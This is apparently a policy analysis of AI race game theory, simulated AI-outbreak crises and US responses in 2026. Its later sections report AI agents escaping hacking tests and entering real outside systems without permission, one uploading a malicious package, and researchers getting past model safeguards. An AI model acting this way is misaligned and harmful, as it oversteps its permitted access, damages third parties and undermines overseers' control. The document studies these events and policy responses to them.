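In this model, one racing country causes the entire shared cost, and a second adds nothing to it. If the rival is already racing, restraint makes nobody safer, so racing is always better, however large c becomes. In the worked game, each racer adds its own danger, so restraint can be the better choice above 8% even when the rival races. Abraham and colleagues list greater danger from two racers as a possible extension. That seems the better assumption for outbreaks, since agents could escape from the losing developer as easily as from the winning one.

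The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) makes the same distinction about AI far more capable than people. It calculates that if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%, however bad it would be to lose the race. Similarly, in the worked game, the gain of 4 determines whether joint restraint can be stable at all, while the loss of 8 determines how much assurance a country needs.

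*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds two such thresholds in a model where one country may be ahead. It assumes that a racing country that wins has a 15% chance of disaster. If the countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that joint restraint is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once that ratio reaches about 8.9, restraint is each country's best choice whatever its rival does.

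Roussel and colleagues find that a country that is ahead will pause at a lower level of fear than the country behind it, because the leader expects to win anyway while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. They call the case where only the leader pauses "subversion". American developers lead in late 2026, so Beijing might need more convincing to pause than Washington, even if both agreed on the cause. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, but the conclusion about laggards is inconvenient for that campaign.

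Hostility can also affect how carefully developers race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can improve their chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. "Enmity" measures how bad each team would find a rival's success, from 0 if it is indifferent to 1 if this would be as bad as a disaster. Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, and the greatest possible difference in capability counts for as much as abandoning every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 50% at an enmity of 1 and zero at an enmity of one half. Blaming the maker of the model behind an outbreak may well increase enmity between rivals. If it did, it would encourage developers to cut precautions as well as to stay in the race.

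The strongest disagreement comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In this model a race is already under way, and it ends when one country deploys AGI. If the AGI is safe, that country takes nearly all the benefit. If it is not, both countries suffer the same catastrophe. A country gains by going first, compared with following, by

πₛV − I + D(πₛ − πᵣ)

where V is the value of the prize, I is the investment needed, D is the cost of a catastrophe, and πₛ and πᵣ are the chances that the country's own AGI and its rival's would be safe. If the two chances are equal, the last term is zero and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the choice. Tan concludes that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of ending everything, will fail to slow the race.

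The last term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is positive if a country thinks its own AGI would be safer. Suppose D is 100 and an outbreak on a Chinese model persuades Washington that Chinese AGI has a 94% chance of being safe, while American AGI still has a 98% chance. The premium is then 4, equal to the whole gain from racing alone in the worked game. According to Tan, attributing an outbreak to the model's particular maker intensifies the race, most of all for the governments that fear catastrophe most.

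In Tan's model, winning the race prevents the rival's accident because nobody else deploys after the first country has done so, whereas in the worked game both countries' developers remain dangerous if both race. The worked game fits outbreaks better, because an American lead would not stop agents from escaping a Chinese laboratory unless Washington used the lead to close that laboratory. Officials who expect such a decisive victory would still feel the saviour premium. Tan is also right that a race already under way is hard to leave. Even in the assurance game, two governments will both race if each expects the other to.

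Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question how much a country would gain by winning the race. Powerful AI gives a country a decisive advantage only if the country stays in control of it. If an outbreak reveals a general weakness in how developers control their agents, a government should lower its estimate of what it would gain by winning, as well as raise its estimate of the danger.

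### Where the assumptions are weakest

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that countries don't make decisions themselves. Presidents, ministries and companies make them, and their interests differ. A developer might collect much of the gain from racing but suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it could want to race at a level of danger that would make its government stop. It would also benefit from spreading a maker-specific explanation whenever an outbreak came from another developer's model. A president facing an election may worry more about looking weak this year than about a catastrophe that might happen in the next decade. These pressures would mostly favour racing, although public anger after an outbreak could favour restraint.

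In the game, whether joint restraint can last depends on whether developers' chance of causing a catastrophe is 3% or 6%. No government will know that chance so precisely, and one outbreak is very little evidence from which to estimate it. Karl Mueller, in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever the facts are. Leaders can also overlook an option. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum that considered what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, but left out the possibility that neither would.

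The game also assumes that a catastrophe would hurt both countries equally. Suppose the United States would lose 100 but China only 50, perhaps because China had connected fewer important services to AI. China's thresholds would double to 8% and 16%. At a danger of 6%, China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States would then race too. Both would also race if the countries were reversed. This complicates the case for resilience, since a country that can survive a catastrophe more easily has less reason to avoid causing one. But if resilience also means that a country loses less by falling behind, it reduces the fear Jervis considers most important.

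Finally, neither side in the worked game can check what the other is doing. Verification could provide the assurance that joint restraint needs, and it could also change the payoffs, because a country that is caught quickly gains less by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a race that begins when one country breaks an agreement. That country has little more than an even chance of winning if detection is fast, and a much better chance if it is slow. If inspection halved both the gain from racing alone and the loss from being left behind, the thresholds in the worked game would fall to 2% and 4%. At a danger of 6%, restraint would then be best whatever the rival did.

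Repeated choices would help for a similar reason. If the 2% game were repeated, a country that raced while its rival restrained itself would gain 2 once, but it would lose 4 in every later round if the rival retaliated by racing. That threat is enough to sustain restraint if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation can survive this way when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development yields more in the meantime than a race. Retaliation is possible only if a country can detect that its rival has raced.

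Detection may be hard to arrange. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are so closely connected that inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. Inspection could even make a race more dangerous if it revealed how close the competitors were. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know exactly how capable they both are. Inspectors would therefore do best to confirm that a country is keeping its promises while revealing as little as possible about how good its models are.

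## What officials chose in simulated AI crises

The worked game takes each government's beliefs as given. Researchers run tabletop exercises to learn what officials might believe and choose in a real crisis. Players take government roles, hear a briefing on an invented emergency and argue about what to do. Each exercise in RAND's "Day After AGI" series is built around a sudden crisis involving very capable AI. One of them, Robot Insurgency, features an outbreak. RAND ran it four times over two months starting in spring 2025, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

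### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Each run lasted two hours. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The four runs had 50 players in total, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts.

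In the first turn, players learn that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, and the players discuss who it might be and what the president should do.

In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories, an outbreak far worse than any incident of 2026. They don't communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

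Players wanted very different responses depending on whom they thought responsible.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI agent | Cooperate rapidly to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

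The players thought the United States would have to choose between mobilising against China around Taiwan and working closely with China to contain agents all over the world, because doing both would be very difficult. They therefore considered it very important to find out quickly who was behind the attack.

No group received evidence that China was guilty. In the first turn the attacker was unknown, and in the second it was the agents. When players called a Chinese attack an act of war, they were saying what they would do if China turned out to be responsible, but their calls for cooperation were about the crisis they faced. With proof of a Chinese attack and a real decision about starting a war, they might have been more cautious or angrier.

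China's role in this comparison also differs from its role in an outbreak on a Chinese open-weight model. The players were imagining that the Chinese government had attacked the United States, not that a Chinese company had published a model that somebody else lost control of. Smith and colleagues give no country of origin for the model behind the agents.

The players asked for a reliable way to establish the "origin or owner" of AI agents and a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. They said they would use the origin to choose a response and decide how to act internationally, for example by rallying other countries against a dangerous attacker. This suggests the source would have influenced their decisions. But "origin or owner" could mean the developer that trained the model or the person who launched it, and the players may not have separated the two.

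### Cooperation without restraint

Players identified "no-regret" options that made sense to them whoever was responsible. The players would strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and prepare plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. These measures would be as useful against agents running on an American model as on a Chinese one, so the model's source should make little difference to these choices.

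Players in all four runs said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue agent. They wanted the United States to set up a back channel to Beijing in advance, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat when they needed to coordinate. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans for an AI incident line shortly before the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi.

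A crisis line does not help if the other side refuses to answer. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Chinese officials refused American calls on the existing military crisis line during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. In the article, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days or longer. An outbreak could grow a great deal in that time. Players in one run of Robot Insurgency also said that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they wanted a secure way to communicate that did not depend on those networks.

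Although the players wanted to cooperate with China, they worried that it or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter "opportunistic aggression" while the United States was busy with the attack. Beijing might well see American deterrence as preparation for the pre-emptive move the players had discussed in the first turn, especially if it did not yet believe the agents were out of control.

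In every run, at least some players argued that only AI could defend the country against AI-enabled cyberattacks. They wanted a plan for continuing AI research and development during an attack, so that the United States could quickly build and deploy new defensive systems. Such systems would provide the defensive gain from the worked game, which can restore the incentive to race even when both governments accept a shared-cause explanation. The players did not have to consider how Beijing would interpret an American rush to develop stronger AI during a crisis.

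Smith and colleagues list seven key issues, seven capabilities and five plans that came out of the discussions. None of them is a limit on training or releasing AI models. The closest are ways to shut down robots and other machines connected to the internet. Players could have suggested limits, since the first turn asked them how to prevent future attacks. Some may have done so, but their suggestions may not have fit the report's categories, which are mainly about preparing to respond. As reported, though, the cooperation players wanted with China was joint emergency response. Two governments could work together to clear agents from their networks and still resume racing the following month.

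### When the danger is China's lead

In another RAND exercise, Cyber Surprise, China has used AI to gain an advantage in cyber operations. RAND ran it six times, and players favoured aggressive responses. Together with Robot Insurgency, it suggests that American players respond aggressively to Chinese strength in AI and cooperatively to AI that nobody controls. An outbreak on a Chinese open-weight model would be evidence both that Chinese developers can build formidable hacking agents and that China could not control them. Neither exercise tests which would matter more to officials.

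Players' beliefs about AI also seem to affect their choices. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company announces that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or hindering China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

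This is roughly what the worked game predicts, since a government that sees more danger in AI has less reason to race. But Predd and colleagues describe players who disagreed about the same scenario. Their views on safety may have come from their jobs, their politics or their general attitude to China, any of which could also explain what they recommended. The exercise didn't test whether a frightening accident would make a player switch camps.

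In Viral Uplift, a third scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people and groups who might misuse them. Officials would face a similar choice after an AI outbreak that runs on an open-weight model, when they could blame the model or whoever launched it. The capability players most wanted was better surveillance and early warning of disease. An accident involving AI did not make limits on AI their first priority, although a pandemic gives people an obvious reason to think about public health first.

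### Exercises outside the RAND series

Doubt about who attacked can also slow a government's response. In a set of cyberattack wargames described in a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was responsible. But in Robot Insurgency, players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. In an outbreak, officials might not know whom to blame but would have good reason to expect more damage. That urgency would add to the temptation to blame the model's developer before anyone has found out who launched it.

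*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest exercise that comes close to testing the effect of the model itself. Groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the government lost the leverage it had had over FlowGPT.

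The officials found it awkward to act against FlowGPT, a strategic asset, because they would have had to admit their own failure and accept political and economic damage. US officials could be similarly reluctant if an outbreak came from a leading American company, although their government would not necessarily have funded that company. The officials in the simulation also depended on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

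When the open-weight model appeared, the players worried about how to monitor it or make it safer. But the model's openness, its safeguards and the government's relationship with its developer all changed at once. Every group had also seen FlowGPT first, so the players were already in the middle of a crisis. And the attackers in this exercise were criminals using AI as a tool, so the players could blame someone other than the developer.

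A more recent American exercise simulated a deliberate attack. The Washington think tank CSIS ran the game, *Red Kraken*, with members of two committees of the House of Representatives on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A bipartisan group defended American transport networks during a 2027 crisis over Taiwan, while an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine played China. The agent first attacked West Coast ports, then the commercial software that the military depends on to ship supplies.

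CSIS's write-up opens with the OpenAI incident and a speech by Xi, and presents both as reasons to strengthen American cyber defences against Chinese attacks, even though the incident was an accident at an American company. The incident can't explain why the organisers chose China as the attacker, because they must have planned the game before the announcement.

### How far to trust the players' choices

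Four runs of Robot Insurgency are a small sample, and the researchers changed the scenario slightly between runs. Players in the same room also influence one another, so 50 players supply much less evidence than 50 separate interviews would. Smith and colleagues often state whether an idea came up in one run, two or all four, but they don't state how many players regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war, or whether officials and analysts gave different answers. Separate results from the run made up entirely of officials would be especially useful.

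The players were not typical of the people who would make these decisions. RAND looked for officials whose agencies dealt with AI or whose responsibilities AGI might affect, and for policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Such people may find it easier than most to believe that AI agents could act without orders. They also had to accept this because it was part of the briefing in the second turn. In a real outbreak, some members of the committee would probably keep arguing that a government was secretly controlling the agents.

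Donors to the RAND centre that ran the exercises include Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both long-standing supporters of work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings. The research team deliberately emphasised loss of control, and the scenario gave players an extreme threat against which Beijing's help would be valuable, though it did not force them to want that help. Players might have been less interested in cooperating in a smaller outbreak, with no deaths and damage in only a few countries.

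Nobody played the Chinese government in Robot Insurgency, so the players could assume that China would share information if asked. They never had to respond to a refusal, a false statement or an accusation that the agents were American. They also faced no political consequences, whereas a real official who recommended working with Beijing a week after an attack on Los Angeles would have to defend that advice before Congress and on television. Developers would also lobby against any restrictions on their models. These pressures would probably make cooperation harder than it was in the exercise, especially if the model was Chinese.

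The exercises are also becoming dated. RAND ran Robot Insurgency in spring 2025, before any AI agent had escaped from a developer's test and broken into another company. Players today would have a real incident to argue from, and would know it began in an American laboratory.

Rich Girven, who works on RAND's series of exercises, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The results are best read as a list of considerations that experienced people raise when presented with the problem. They give good reason to think that officials would care whether an attack was deliberate, but they are much weaker evidence of what the United States would do.

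Simulated crises offer almost no evidence on how the source of the model affects officials' choices. Robot Insurgency compares an attack by a state with a loss of control. No published exercise appears to keep the outbreak the same and change only whose model is behind it. An unpublished one may exist, since according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the centre has run hundreds of simulations, far more than its public reports describe. Smith and colleagues planned to repeat Robot Insurgency, but the changes they mention are faster attribution and better-protected infrastructure, not a different source for the model.

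### An exercise that would vary only the source

Researchers could fill this gap with a fairly simple experiment. They would write one outbreak scenario and randomly assign groups of players to versions that differ only in the source of the model. In every version, the agents would do the same damage on the same number of machines in the same countries, and investigators would be equally confident about the model and equally ignorant of who launched it. Each group would see one version and would not know that others existed.

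The cleanest comparison is between an American and a Chinese open-weight model. Neither developer can stop the agents, so any difference in how American players respond must come from the developer's nationality. A closed American model is harder to match, because its developer might end the outbreak within hours. It would be better to ask for players' decisions on the first morning, before the developer has tried to cut the agents off. If the scenario instead said that thieves had copied the weights, players would also be reacting to the theft. Adding a closed Chinese model would let researchers separate the effect of nationality from that of openness.

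Players would vote privately on a fixed list of measures before they knew the source, and again as soon as they learned it, before any discussion. The list should include both racing and restraint measures, and separate them from containment measures, such as sharing technical evidence with Beijing and clearing infected machines together. Otherwise researchers could mistake help with an emergency for a willingness to accept limits. Players who voted to ban the model behind the outbreak should also have to say whether they would ban an equally dangerous model from the other country.

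Both ballots should also ask players how likely an American developer is to cause a similar outbreak within two years, because the American choice in the worked game depends on that belief. If players' estimates rose as much after an outbreak on a Chinese model as after one on an American model, the players would be accepting a shared-cause explanation.

After the group discusses the scenario and makes a recommendation, the facilitator could reveal that a careless student in a third country launched the agents. Another vote would test whether participants shift blame from the model's developer to the student or keep their first judgment.

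Testing whether the model's source changes players' choices would take more players than Robot Insurgency had. Suppose that 50% of players would support new limits on American developers after an outbreak on an American open-weight model, but only 30% after one on a Chinese open-weight model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 90 players for each version, or eight groups of 12. The two open-weight versions would take 16 groups, and adding the closed American model would bring the total to 24. That is ambitious, but by October 2025 Girven's team had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios in about a year. Finding enough officials would be harder, so analysts might have to fill many of the seats, with officials spread evenly across the versions.

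The experiment would also need Chinese players, in separate groups that saw the same versions. Serving officials might be unwilling to depart from their government's position even in a private vote, so retired officials and scholars may be the best available. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, according to AsiaOne, and it might help researchers find such players.

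AI players would be cheaper, but they are a poor substitute for people. CSIS was impressed by how well its agent imitated Beijing, but could not use the game to check the agent's choices against those of real Chinese officials. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) reports that the human team was more willing than the AI team to threaten force and use offensive cyber operations. The AI systems of 2024 are long out of date, but work with newer ones has not settled whether AI players can stand in for people. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players and concludes that researchers still don't know why such players escalate. An experiment on how nationality affects blame would be hard to interpret if researchers didn't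 know why the players acted as they did.

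## When the model comes from an American frontier developer

If rogue agents are running on a closed American model, the US government knows which company to contact. The developer has offices, executives and bank accounts in the United States. It can block user accounts or withdraw the model, regulators can demand its logs, and anyone whose computers the agents damaged can sue it in an American court. None of this requires help from Beijing. The obvious response is therefore restraint at home. The government would make the developer turn the model off, then require it and its competitors to prove that their next models are safer.

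Officials might still hesitate to damage a leading American company, as the European players hesitated over FlowGPT. The events of 2026 show how far American officials went when only American companies were to blame, though none of them was an outbreak.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The best evidence of how fast the government can act predates the summer's breaches. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable and Mythos models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the rule applied worldwide, even to foreigners on Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, and announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

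The Commerce Department took two leading models offline with an unpublished letter, although the government had promised to leave AI companies alone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that a year before the letter, in May 2025, the department announced it would rescind an earlier export rule on AI because it "would have stifled American innovation".

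Officials were worried about people getting round the models' safeguards, not about agents acting on their own. An American company had reportedly told them that researchers could do this and use the models' full hacking skills, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. One of the legal grounds in the letter was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic considered the weaknesses in the safeguards minor and said that other companies' models had them too.

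The order mixed restraint with racing, since it limited an American company's product at considerable cost to the company but also kept a useful capability away from rivals. Just Security could not explain why officials had singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had named the company a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that officials held a grudge.

The government soon began to lift its restrictions. On 26 June it exempted "certain trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5, and Anthropic said these included American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 30 June, 18 days after sending the letter, the Commerce Department withdrew the order. By mid-July, Hugging Face's investigators could try Fable on their attack logs.

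Shutting off a closed model during an outbreak would probably be as quick as it was in June, and as indiscriminate. Everyone lost access then, including the people who would have used the models for defence, and officials took two weeks to agree on the first exemptions. They might not have two weeks in an outbreak, so they would do better to list the exempt defenders beforehand.

The order's legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown writes that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology. The order also counted remote use of a model as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees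 in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In a real emergency, a developer would probably comply before the courts ruled, as Anthropic did. But the order covered only foreign persons' access. It would not have applied to agents that a company's American staff launched inside their own test, which is how the incident a few weeks later began.

### Four companies, one kind of accident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and other developers soon reported similar cases. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software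 repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

When four competitors have the same kind of accident within a few months, a shared cause looks much more likely than carelessness at a single company. Agents that are good at hacking and keep trying until they finish a task seem likely to use any gap in a test. But all four companies are American and all the incidents began in tests, so a sceptic in Beijing could answer that the shared cause is how American companies test their models. That would be only partly reassuring, because any developer that wants to know how well its model can hack has to run such tests.

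### What Washington did about the breaches

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI named its own models, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in the House of Representatives. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, and companies would have to maintain the ability to do so. They would also have to report incidents to the department within 15 days, and a company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

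Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill, which covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in such a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. The bill would apply to an outbreak that began with a paying customer's agents if the model had cost more than $100 million in computing to train and sales of access to it had brought in at least $500 million in the previous year.

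On 10 August, House Democrats sent a letter with 29 signatures to OpenAI and one with 22 to Anthropic. According to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), they asked how the agents escaped, how the companies had monitored them and what protocols Anthropic had introduced since. They also called for hearings.

The breaches were only one reason Congress paid far more attention in September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links the new bipartisan efforts to the insiders' warnings. It is hard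 to tell how much attention the breaches would have drawn on their own, but the warnings would probably have been less persuasive without them.

Two senators wrote to OpenAI on 10 September. According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026), the Republican Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen demanded that federal cybersecurity agencies get immediate access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models. OpenAI pointed to the detailed report it had already published. That week the independent senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, along with a pause in advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

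Other legislators wanted AI systems and their developers inspected. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their existing bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger. The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to accept independent audits. OpenAI supported parts of the bill in September, the first time it had backed a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

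The bill appealed to developers because it would also stop states from imposing their own new requirements for audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators worked on a draft that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable care and let Washington block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. OpenAI was again the most supportive company. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

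Campaigners made the same complaint. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a broad coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked for binding federal standards and mandatory audits (ARI, 2026). They also wanted states to stay free to go further. The signatories blamed technology companies in general and did not mention China.

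Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Altman declined to appear. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, replied that victims could already try suing for negligence or defective products, but that criminal law usually requires proof of human intent. He suggested strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove fault, for agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. By the next day, Hawley had a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy. Graham (2026) explains in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that it would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law.

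| Proposal | What it would do | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require an off switch; let Homeland Security order its use | In a House committee in late November |
| FRONTIER Act | Require independent audits; limit new state rules | Introduced; Trahan proposed softening the limit on states in November |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI | Sponsors seeking a vote in mid-September |
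| Senate draft | Impose a duty of care; let Washington block unsafe models; override state laws | Under negotiation in September |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligent AI; pause advanced development until rules exist | Announced in September |
| Hawley and Murphy | Make developers and operators liable for agents' hacking | Introduced by 1 October |

Congress had enacted none of these by the end of November. The House left for a six-week election recess in September without acting. Lieu still hoped to pass his bill before the new Congress met in January, when he would join the leadership of a Democratic majority.

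The executive branch did more, mostly with the companies' consent. In early August the government introduced its voluntary security review of advanced models before release, though it had been preparing the review since an executive order on 2 June, well before the breaches. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, according to Nextgov, the outlet that published Graham's article. Nextgov had also reported that month that OpenAI agents had accessed Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission data and tried to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier to regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models.

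Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, used compulsory powers against the developers over safety incidents. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September. Two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had sent both companies formal demands. In each demand, which ran to more than 50 pages, the agency asked about security incidents and safeguards and requested marketing material and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Curi's article. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

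Consumer protection law is an odd way to respond to this incident, because Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, not a customer whom OpenAI had misled. The FTC can punish a company whose safety practices fall short of its promises, which may be why it wanted the marketing material. But it cannot use that power to license models or decide which tests they must pass.

The courts may matter more in the end. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. The group asked for an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's computers without permission, and sought no money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the group won, OpenAI would face a legally binding limit without a vote in Congress.

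### The argument that China would take the lead

The main argument against new rules was that they would let China win. On 13 September, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". The next day, President Trump posted that the fear that AI would destroy humanity was a "HOAX" and that President Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". In another post, reported in eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

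Some senators who took the danger seriously also worried about China. At Hawley's hearing, the Democrat Gary Peters described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. The Republican Joni Ernst wanted stronger safeguards but no halt. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused the administration of looking the other way, but he also asked for a classified briefing covering both the testing of American models and Chinese access to advanced chips.

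The Democrat Ruben Gallego replied that he doubted a country that severely restricts the internet and social media would allow "AI rogue agents to go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy and society. Thorbecke (2026) agrees in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writing that China already has burdensome AI rules, so American legislators can no longer use China as an excuse for doing nothing.

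Ernst and Gallego disagreed about whether China would also hold back, which is the belief that matters in an assurance game. Evidence that American agents are dangerous doesn't show how Beijing would respond to American restraint, so it doesn't settle their disagreement.

Both senators had some evidence for their views. Gallego was right that Beijing wants control over agents. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) reports that China was drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents, along with safeguards against agents that evade controls or attack outside systems. But a government can restrict what agents do on its own networks and still build more capable models as fast as it can. Ernst was talking about the speed of development, and Chinese experts later supported her reading. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's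 national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected the American calls to slow down and said that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

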